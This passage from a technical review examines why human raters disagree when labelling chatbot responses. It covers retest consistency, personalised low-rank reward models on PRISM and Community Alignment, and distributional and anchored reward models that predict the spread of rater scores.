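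A judge can also use context without understanding what it shows about the user. Some personalised reward models receive a list of a user's past choices between responses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, swapped the labels in these lists so that every response the user had chosen appeared as rejected. The lists now described someone with the opposite tastes, yet only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed.

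Some predictions should have stayed the same, since people with opposite tastes can still agree that one response is better. But the models did use the lists, as including them raised accuracy during training from about 48% to 97% on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used other clues, such as the user's earlier questions. A reward model might similarly learn that people who ask about pharmacology prefer long answers, and keep predicting this for a pharmacology student who has always chosen short ones.

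Chatbots have the same difficulty when they write. In *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), models drafted formal messages for users whose stored preferences included jokes, emojis and nicknames. All ten models could recall every preference when asked, but they often applied preferences where they didn't belong, as in a message to an insurance agent that opened with "It's Rambo here!" GPT-5.2 applied preferences in 41% of the cases where it shouldn't have, and Gemini 3 Pro in 86%.

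Telling the models to apply preferences only where they suited the task cut Gemini's figure to 13% and GPT-5.2's to 22%, and the models still applied nearly as many of the suitable ones. Yoon and colleagues tested only cases where it was clear whether a preference was suitable. It is harder to say whether a parent's preference for detailed answers should still count when they are asking about antibiotics from a waiting room.

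## How much disagreement is inconsistency or stable personal taste

Two raters who know exactly who the user is may still disagree, either because a rater doesn't always give the same answer twice or because their tastes differ consistently across prompts. The imagined-user hypothesis could explain at most the disagreement that remains after accounting for these two causes.

### Judging the same pair twice

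Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to imagine a user. After three days, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 cases (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called a response much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only slightly better.

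Suppose each person has a settled preference on every pair, and each vote matches it 80% of the time. Two votes by the same person agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The same calculation applies to two different people who have identical settled preferences and picture the same user, so they would also agree only 68% of the time. If each response were chosen half the time, their kappa would be 0.36.

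That isn't a ceiling for all raters, since OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ten people is also a very small sample. Even if the 75 repeats were independent, the standard error would be more than five points. The researchers cited the difference between strong and slight preferences as their reason for leaving slight ones out of their main tests, but that difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

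Some of the 24 changes may have been ties rather than reversals. Participants had preferred one response in each of the 75 pairs the first time, so a tie the second time counted as a change. In the main data, they called a tie in 148 of 821 judgements. If they did so equally often in the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were ties and only about ten were reversals. The calculation with the 80% chance does not account for ties.

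Some repeated judgements are much steadier. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then later rescored some pairs with the order reversed. No repeat score differed from the original by more than one point. This is a lenient test, but it suggests people can compare chatbot responses consistently when the question leaves little room for taste and doesn't involve a user.

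### Comparing raters with themselves and with each other

A retest is more informative when several raters have judged the same items, because researchers can then compare how often raters contradict their own earlier judgments with how often they disagree with each other. In the memory study, only one person judged each pair.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for four language tasks. Sixteen crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each task and relabelled them two weeks later.

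| Task | Two raters gave the same label | One rater repeated the label |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| All four tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Raters disagreed with each other on 33.3% of labels and with their own earlier labels on 25.8%, so they disagreed with themselves more than three-quarters as often as with each other. Even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless raters can't explain the inconsistency.

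The gap between the two columns is the part of the disagreement that lasting differences between raters could explain. It is widest, at 14 points, for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and only about 6 points for offensiveness. The researchers had expected social judgements such as offensiveness to be more subjective.

None of these tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses, and the researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed. They had hoped to use the two measures to sort items by the cause of disagreement. An item would be subjective if raters disagreed with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous, difficult or poorly labelled if they also disagreed with themselves.

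Their data didn't support this scheme. Two researchers read the items and labelled each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but agreed poorly, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47. Their final labels had no significant relationship with the two kinds of agreement. Harvey and colleagues argue that error, ambiguity and subjectivity call for different changes to the annotation process, but that advice is hard to follow if trained researchers can't tell the causes apart by reading the items.

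Researchers also rarely retest annotators. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing research, which holds more than 80,000 papers, and found only 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their labels, though many of the others had no annotators. Over half of the 56 dealt with machine translation. Most of the papers that described their timing had repeated items within a single session, when annotators may remember their earlier answers. Two studies that varied the interval between labels found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

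### Different scores for the same reply

The best evidence on repeated judgements of chatbot replies comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), although it wasn't designed for that purpose. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the corresponding number from 1 to 100 that was recorded. Their instructions did not define a good reply. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more thought than a simple choice and so adds some noise to each person's scores.

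Some participants happened to score nearly the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs of scores, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (19.9%). The task took 70 minutes on average, so most of the repeats were probably less than an hour apart. One participant scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at both 89 and 15. The greeting that one participant scored at 10, 50 and 100 also comes from this dataset.

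These are ratings of single replies, so a 15-point shift may not change which of two replies a person prefers. Participants saw up to four replies at once at the start of a conversation, and a greeting may look worse beside a better one. In 71 of the 136 cases, the prompt or reply was similar but not identical, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in quality.

The 19.9% could also be too low. The published average gap across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points. To produce that average, the 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by at least 59 points on average, but the 44 cases the researchers examined closely averaged 35. One of the published figures may be wrong or cover a different set of pairs.

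### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and readings of "helpful"

In each of those 44 cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were identical. The researchers selected the cases because the scores differed, so the cases may show why people change their scores but can't show how often they do.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, including the greeting. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in the 1960s that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because many had no opinion. A developer can't learn what a person values from a score that reflects a non-attitude.

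Another 14 were constructed preferences, formed on the spot. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. The last case looked like a real opinion that was still forming.

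The line between non-attitudes and constructed preferences depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that people have nothing to prefer in a routine greeting but have several reasonable things to consider in a controversial question. Their finding that every inconsistent score on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition. The person who scored the greeting inconsistently may have found it friendly the first time and useless later.

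Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who would choose A in 75% of contexts weakly prefers it, and that training on this preference can be defensible. But a rater judging the antibiotics pair might picture a student three times out of four and always choose the answer that suits the user they picture. That rater would also choose the long answer 75% of the time, and the reward model would learn how often the rater pictures a student, which may have little to do with how often students ask.

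Some raters disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, which is neither inconsistency nor stable personal taste. A retest can't detect this, because it compares each rater only with themselves. Researchers could interview raters, or check whether answers to several questions meant to measure helpfulness correlate in the same way across different groups of raters.

Carelessness is a simpler explanation for changing scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who pass attention checks are still inconsistent. They also cite PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness scores for prompts. Annotators with above-median inconsistency gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random errors alone shouldn't push scores in one direction. But part of the 13-point difference may come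 from the scale, because an annotator who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### What raters do before they disagree

Reading behaviour can also help separate carelessness from hesitation. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. The software blurred the text except where the rater pointed the mouse, so it could record what each rater read and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

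In about 18% of cases, raters went back and forth between the two responses before choosing, and this was more common among raters who disagreed with one another. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Both results suggest that many splits come from close decisions, since raters with firm but different ideas of the user would have less reason to hesitate.

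Raters may also hesitate because they lack context about the user. A rater might go back and forth because the long antibiotics answer would suit a student and the short one a parent, and nothing in the prompt shows which of them is asking. Raters returned to the prompt in 26.1% of cases, perhaps to look for clues about what the user wanted, but they weren't asked why. After each choice, they picked a reason from a list that included "More Helpful" and "More Concise" but nothing about the person asking.

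Skimming explained little of the disagreement. Raters who agreed read 58% of the words and those who disagreed read 57%, counting a word as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed, but switching between responses was more common among those who disagreed. Raters mostly reread the response they later chose, so de Langis and colleagues interpret much of the rereading as a final check.

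### Whether disagreement follows the rater

If raters have lasting tastes, their past votes should help predict their next one. A common way to test this is a low-rank reward model, which gives each rater a personal reward built from a few shared parts. It starts with a frozen reward model, meaning one whose internal settings no longer change, which turns a prompt $x$ and response $y$ into a long list of numbers $e(x,y)$, called an embedding. The reward for rater $u$ is

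$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

All raters share the matrix $V$, which contains the directions in which responses can differ. Each rater $u$ has their own weights $w_u$ on those directions. If a direction happened to correspond to length, a rater who likes long answers would have a positive weight on it, and one who likes short answers would have a negative weight. "Low-rank" means there are few directions, perhaps eight, compared with the thousands of numbers in the embedding.

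The method is appealing because a developer can add a new person by estimating only a few weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a finding that ten comparisons are enough.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) separates raters' shared preferences from their personal ones by writing each rater's weights as $w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$, where $\bar{w}$ is the same for everyone and $\delta_u$ is the rater's own departure from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one shared reward. If personal taste matters, this shared reward should predict held-out votes less accurately than the personal rewards do.

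They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, whose raters followed their own opinions. They used 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each, and 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. They also created 60 artificial raters with known tastes to check that the method could recover those tastes.

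| Data | Comparison | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented raters | Own reward against another rater's | +0.40 |
| PRISM | Own reward against another rater's | about 0.00 |
| Community Alignment | Own reward against another rater's | about 0.00 |
| Community Alignment | With personal terms against without | −0.0007 |
| Community Alignment, new raters with 5 pairs each | With personal terms against without | −0.0124 |
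| Community Alignment, new raters with 50 pairs each | With personal terms against without | −0.0053 |

For people in the real datasets, a reward fitted to someone else worked about as well as their own. The difference in accuracy (−0.0007) was smaller than the variation between runs (0.0019). For new raters, personal weights slightly lowered accuracy, probably because the method was fitting noise in a small number of votes. In Community Alignment, the shared reward predicted about 67% of held-out votes, compared with 64% for the original reward model, and knowing who cast the votes did not help predict the rest.

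### How the researchers checked the null result

The controls use invented raters to check whether the method can detect personal taste, because a method that can't would find none even if it existed. In 37% of the pairs, at least one invented rater preferred A and another preferred B. A single shared reward predicted only 52% of their votes, while each rater's own reward predicted 91%.

Eldagla and colleagues then added an artificial preference to PRISM itself. They chose one direction in the embeddings, removed any existing preference along it, and divided raters into two groups with opposite preferences. With only 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. So PRISM has enough data per person to find a strong, simple difference.

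They also checked whether the method had suppressed personal differences, since the fitting procedure normally penalises large values of $\delta_u$. Personal terms still added nothing without that penalty. Restricting the Community Alignment test to people with at least 200 or at least 250 pairs made no difference either.

The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence for personal weights. The released code for LoRe, an older method, stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation, and accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed the error, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than that of the original reward model.

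### What the null result cannot exclude

The planted tastes were unusually easy to find. The simulated raters never made mistakes, and the researchers left out pairs on which those raters were nearly indifferent. The tastes were also linear in the embeddings, as the method assumes. The weakest taste planted in PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find a weaker one.

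The frozen embeddings may also have lost details that individuals disagree about, because they come from a reward model trained to score responses for people in general. Tastes can also depend on the subject. Someone who likes long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking has a stable taste, but a single weight on length can't represent it because it averages the two preferences.

The accuracy measure can miss stable differences between raters even when the model represents them perfectly, because personal terms improve accuracy only when they change the predicted winner. Suppose half the raters choose the long antibiotics answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time. The best prediction for every rater is the long answer, which is right 75% of the time with or without personal terms. Yet a rater asked twice would make the same choice 67% of the time on average,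 while two random raters would agree only 62.5% of the time.

The responses may also have given people too little to disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that standard methods struggled to learn differences in cultural values from PRISM because the candidate responses were too alike. A person's preference for traditional values cannot affect a vote if neither response expresses them. The researchers built Community Alignment with more varied responses to address this, so similarity between responses is less likely to explain the null result there.

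PRISM in particular provides little evidence about length and formatting preferences, because its models were instructed to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. The long and short answers about antibiotics could hardly have appeared in it. Its participants also wrote their own prompts, which may already contain some information about their preferences. A shared reward can learn that people who ask a certain kind of question tend to prefer a certain kind of answer, so personal weights would add less.

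*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a separate experiment that avoids the problem of frozen embeddings. In it, 530 PRISM participants returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one model on everyone's PRISM preferences together, and another on the same data while also learning a personal code for each participant. This second training adjusted the language model itself.

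Participants preferred both models to an ordinary model and to one prompted with a description of the participant. But the personal code gave only a marginal advantage over pooled training. This supports the null result, although tastes can change in two years.

### Stable differences between raters in other tasks

Other studies do find that individual raters have consistent habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. Using the labels and explanations, a classifier correctly identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from a single annotation and 96.4% of the time from an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

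This shows that an annotator's individual patterns can be obvious across many judgements even when they can't be seen in a single one. Much of the pattern may be writing style, however, and a classifier can recognise a person's writing without being able to predict which label they will choose. Features such as explanation length and the use of words like "might" were enough to identify who wrote a single explanation 50% of the time. The annotators also used the labels differently, and one chose "neutral" more often than the others.

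Raters' backgrounds have proved less informative. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) analysed judgements of harmful language with a statistical model that gave each rater a personal baseline. In the two datasets analysed in full, no characteristic such as age or gender had a clear effect by itself, though some mattered only for certain texts. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. A model with one fixed weight per rater can represent such a difference only if its directions capture the relevant feature of the text.

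Personal baselines matter less when raters compare responses. A harsh rater may score two replies 20 and 30 while a generous one scores them 70 and 80, but both prefer the second. Studies of ratings can therefore find large, lasting differences between people that never affect a preference label. The analysis of PRISM converted scores into comparisons, which removed these baselines.

### What guesses about the user would leave behind

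Broad, lasting tastes seem to explain little of the disagreement in PRISM and Community Alignment. Tastes that depend on the subject could still explain some of it, as could differences in how strongly people prefer the same response. Different readings of "helpful" could also contribute, because the analysis used only PRISM participants' overall scores for each reply, not their separate answers about helpfulness, and Community Alignment raters voted by personal preference.

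Raters' guesses about the user could look like either stable taste or inconsistency. A rater who always pictures a student would keep choosing long explanations, and a personal weight could capture that habit as if it were taste. If the rater pictures a new user for each prompt, the guesses may favor long answers on one pair and short ones on the next, with no consistent personal pattern. Random mistakes would also produce no such pattern, so its absence isn't evidence that the rater is imagining different users. If a rater pictures a different user when retested on the same pair, a changed choice would look like inconsistency, so some of the large share of disagreement that appears within a single rater could come from changing guesses about the user.

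These datasets are poorly suited to detecting raters' guesses about the user, because PRISM participants scored replies to their own questions and Community Alignment raters had no one else's needs to consider. If researchers used prompts from strangers and asked raters whom they pictured, they could fit one set of weights for each kind of pictured user, such as students or parents, and another for each rater. If guesses about the user caused the disagreement, the pictured user should predict a held-out vote better than the rater's identity does.

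## Reward models that predict disagreement

Developers rarely know which user a rater had in mind, but they do have the prompt and the two responses the rater read. A reward model could try to predict from these how much raters will disagree, as well as which response they will prefer. If this worked, developers could find pairs that divide raters even in datasets with only one label per pair.

### Why a single score hides disagreement

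An ordinary reward model can show disagreement only as a small gap between the scores of two responses, but a small gap could also mean that raters find the responses about equal.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap shrinks when raters diverge. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on one combined label per pair and others on every individual label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For one model, trained on the combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22. When raters significantly preferred opposite responses it rose to 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

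Training on every label made a Bradley-Terry model less confident in general. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, the average probability it assigned to its favoured response fell from 79% to 67%, and where they agreed on a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%. The model's reward gaps on pairs where annotators disagreed still resembled those on pairs where they agreed.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A model ranks pairs from most to least divisive, with the smallest reward gap first. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair with significant disagreement ranks above a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

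If the test sets resembled the full datasets, they contained only about 55 significantly diverging pairs from MultiPref and 75 from HelpSteer2. Each AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04, so these scores are consistent with chance.

### LLM judges on diverging pairs

LLM judges can also reflect a split among annotators by calling a tie. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge with the instructions from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs and 64.6% of pairs with an agreed winner, but the rate for diverging pairs was 65.0% when raters' opposing preferences were significant.

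The judge did respond to similarity between responses, since it named a winner in only 42.6% of the MultiPref pairs that most raters had called a tie. Diverging pairs often contain responses that differ in obvious ways, such as length, and these differences seem to have led the judge to pick one. That choice can be correct, since a judge that predicts the majority should choose A when three raters choose A and one chooses B. But someone who reads only the verdict can't tell that the fourth rater disagreed.

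Judges also favour some ways of handling an unclear request over others. In a separate test with underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. Only a clarifying question could obtain the missing context from the user, so developers who rely on such scores may discourage chatbots from asking.

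More recent judges also agree with one group of raters more than another. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested three open-weight models on MultiPref pairs, including some on which most crowdworkers preferred one response and most experts did not. On these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowdworkers 46.3% of the time and the experts 34.0%. The other two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4, also matched the crowdworkers more often, by 8 and 6 percentage points. One possible reason is that the judges learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but the study could not test this. It also does not show why the two groups differed. Experts may have pictured more knowledgeable users or noticed errors that the crowdworkers missed.

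### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. They also proposed distributional preference learning, which replaces the single score for each response with a distribution. The distribution is meant to cover the scores the response would get as the hidden context varies, for example from one rater to another.

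The simpler version predicts two numbers for each response, a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the score as normally distributed. If raters prefer A to B, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B. When similar pairs produce split votes, the model can lower its loss by moving the means together or by raising the standard deviations. These have different consequences elsewhere, because a response with a large spread should also lose some votes to much weaker rivals.

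The categorical version chooses a fixed set of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

$$-\log\Big(P(s_A > s_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_A = s_B)\Big)$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are independent draws from the two predicted distributions. This version does not assume a bell shape, so it can put high probability on both a low and a high score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two sets and left out which question each rater had answered. They calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. The rest is each model's estimate of the variation due to hidden context.

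| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mixed labels gave the lowest $r^2$ in both versions, so the models did detect hidden context. The exact values are much harder to interpret, because one version attributes 11% of the variation in the helpfulness labels to hidden context and the other attributes 37% for the same labels. The researchers also created the hidden context by mixing answers to two different questions, which is closer to raters reading the instructions differently than to raters imagining different users.

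For one prompt in this experiment, which asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, the response that complied had a higher mean score but also a wider spread, because it was more helpful but less harmless. The researchers therefore ranked responses by a pessimistic score, the level that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeds.

On a set of such prompts, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. The categorical model did so 32.1% of the time when ranking by the mean, but 13.4% of the time when ranking by the pessimistic score. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

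### Learning from the whole vote

The loss above uses only the winner of each comparison. Zhang and colleagues also wanted to learn from ties and from the strength of each preference, so they modelled the difference between the two scores as

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

and set thresholds that turn this difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 is a significant one. The same thresholds with a minus sign apply to B.

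The correlation $\rho$ accounts for raters giving similar responses similar scores. During training, it equals the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. If the scores for both responses have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41 when $\rho$ is 0 and 1 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

Take the antibiotics pair with its 65–35 vote for the long answer, and set $\rho$ to 0 for simplicity. Two quite different predictions fit that vote. In one, the mean difference is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.52. In the other, both are four times as large. The thresholds separate them:

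| Label | Mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.52 | Mean 0.8, standard deviation 2.08 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 1% | 37% |
| A slightly better | 28% | 19% |
| Tie | 63% | 18% |
| B slightly better | 9% | 13% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 13% |

The average preference between two responses can be close to even because most raters see little difference or because many have strong and opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to bring its predicted percentages as close as possible to the actual ones, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between distributions. To find divisive pairs, they then looked for small differences in the means combined with large standard deviations.

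They also built a categorical model for HelpSteer2, which predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It rates a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
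| Mean and variance, loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, whole vote | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five scores | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Training on all the annotators' votes made disagreement somewhat predictable and did not reduce the mean-variance model's accuracy. The five-score model was the best at finding divisive pairs, but its accuracy was about two points lower.

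The earlier loss may be better than its row suggests. Its accuracy of 53.3% is barely above chance, but Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the loss matched ordinary training on their own data. On HelpSteer2, the test is also too small to distinguish its AUROC (0.573) from the newer mean-variance model's (0.582).

An AUROC of 0.615 is a weak signal. Suppose a developer reviews the 10% of MultiPref pairs with the highest divisiveness scores. If the scores for diverging pairs and other pairs are normally distributed with equal variance, about 20% of the reviewed pairs will be significantly diverging, compared with 11% of pairs picked at random. For the five-score model on HelpSteer2, the figures are about 30% and 15%. Reviewers would find diverging pairs nearly twice as fast, but most of the pairs they read would be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues compared only reward models, so a much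 simpler rule, such as flagging pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, might work as well.

### What pairwise votes leave undetermined

The two predictions for the antibiotics pair gave the same 65–35 vote because the mean and the standard deviation grew together. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem is general. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every mean, leaves the predicted votes unchanged. A developer therefore cannot determine both quantities from plain votes, however many they collect.

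A single multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, because the most divisive response would still have the largest spread. But raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could be 1 for the antibiotics question and 4 for a question about necklaces without changing any predicted vote. The two spreads would then not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues' thresholds help, because labels for ties and strong preferences fix the size of the difference between A and B. They don't show how much of the spread in that difference comes from each response.

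Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels for each response, called anchors. These record whether its quality reaches a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$, which is roughly the same as sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances of reaching the two thresholds, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

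Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of raters say a response reaches the first and 50% say it reaches the second, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If only 69% say it reaches the first and 50% still say it reaches the second, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. With enough labels, the anchors can therefore separate a response that everyone finds decent from one that some raters love and others reject.

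In their experiments, Fang and colleagues had an existing reward model, Skywork, or an LLM judge from the DeepSeek-V4 family score each response, and derived both anchor labels from that single score instead of asking raters. The proof assumes that the anchors and the votes reflect the same underlying judgements. An anchor taken from a single machine score contains no information about how much people disagree, so the spread it helps the model learn may partly reflect how hard that machine's scores are to predict.

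The extra labels improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref scored 71.7% with a Bradley-Terry loss that used the share of raters choosing each response. A mean-variance model without anchors scored 73.2%, and models with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. Results were less consistent on PPE-P, a second preference benchmark, where one anchored model scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

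None of the models without anchors learned from Skywork or DeepSeek, so the gains could come just from copying a stronger judge. A fairer comparison would train an ordinary reward model on the same extra labels.

Fang and colleagues also used their models to train a language model and to choose the best of several responses. The anchored models did best at both, as scored by UltraRM-13B, the reward model used as the measure of true quality. Pessimistic scores again improved the choice of responses. These results show that the predicted spread can help avoid responses with unreliable scores, whether or not it matches human disagreement.

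### Predictions with more than one peak

A normal distribution poorly describes the scores of two groups with opposite views. If half the raters give the long antibiotics answer a 5 and half give it a 1, a normal distribution with the right mean makes 3 the most likely score, although nobody chose it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a diffusion network, the kind of model behind many image generators. The network turns random noise into a score in several steps. Different noise leads to different scores, so 32 runs give a rough distribution that can have any shape.

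They compared these predictions with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, where 24.3% of responses had received both low and high helpfulness ratings. The predicted distribution had several peaks for 63.2% of those responses, compared with 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other.

The trend is real, but the errors are large. Given how common each kind of response was, these rates imply that raters almost agreed on nearly half of the responses for which the model predicted several peaks. Each response also had only a few ratings, so one careless rater could make the raters appear split into two groups.

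On average, the predicted distribution was closer to the actual helpfulness ratings than a baseline that gave every response the same distribution. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of the three measures Wang and colleagues used.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a categorical distribution and, like the anchors, adds labels for good, normal and bad responses. It argues that this distribution can capture disagreement among annotators because it can have several peaks. Its main benchmark results don't test this claim, because they measure only how often the model chooses the preferred response. The quality labels changed the overall benchmark average by less than one point.

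### Uses of a predicted spread

The most direct use of a distributional reward model is to find pairs that are likely to be divisive, so that a developer with one label per pair can collect more labels for them or ask raters to explain their votes. When Wang and colleagues had their model skip the 30% of pairs it was least certain about, its accuracy on one helpfulness benchmark rose from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on the rest. An ordinary reward model could also skip pairs whose two scores are close, so some of this gain may not require a distribution.

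Developers can also weaken the training signal from divisive pairs. If several raters judged each pair, the simplest way is to train a Bradley-Terry model on the share of votes instead of the majority choice. This reduces the gap between the two scores and needs no predicted spread. When Fang and colleagues trained language models with the different rewards, responses soon got worse with the majority-label model and the mean-variance model without anchors. The model trained on vote shares did not cause the same deterioration. A predicted spread would be more useful for data with a single label per pair, which has no vote shares.

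A third use is to clean up benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues applied their five-score model to WildBench, which uses LLM judges to compare chatbots on real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts the model rated most divisive. In 21, some chatbots refused and others complied, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of these, a chatbot asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five of the six.

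Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop judges from penalising cautious chatbots, but it would also remove prompts that test whether a chatbot notices missing context. They did not read a random sample for comparison, so it is unclear how much the model's ranking helped. The model found more than twice as many disputes over refusals as underspecified prompts, even though underspecification was a much more common cause of disagreement in the HelpSteer2 data it was trained on.

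### Why the spread does not reveal its cause

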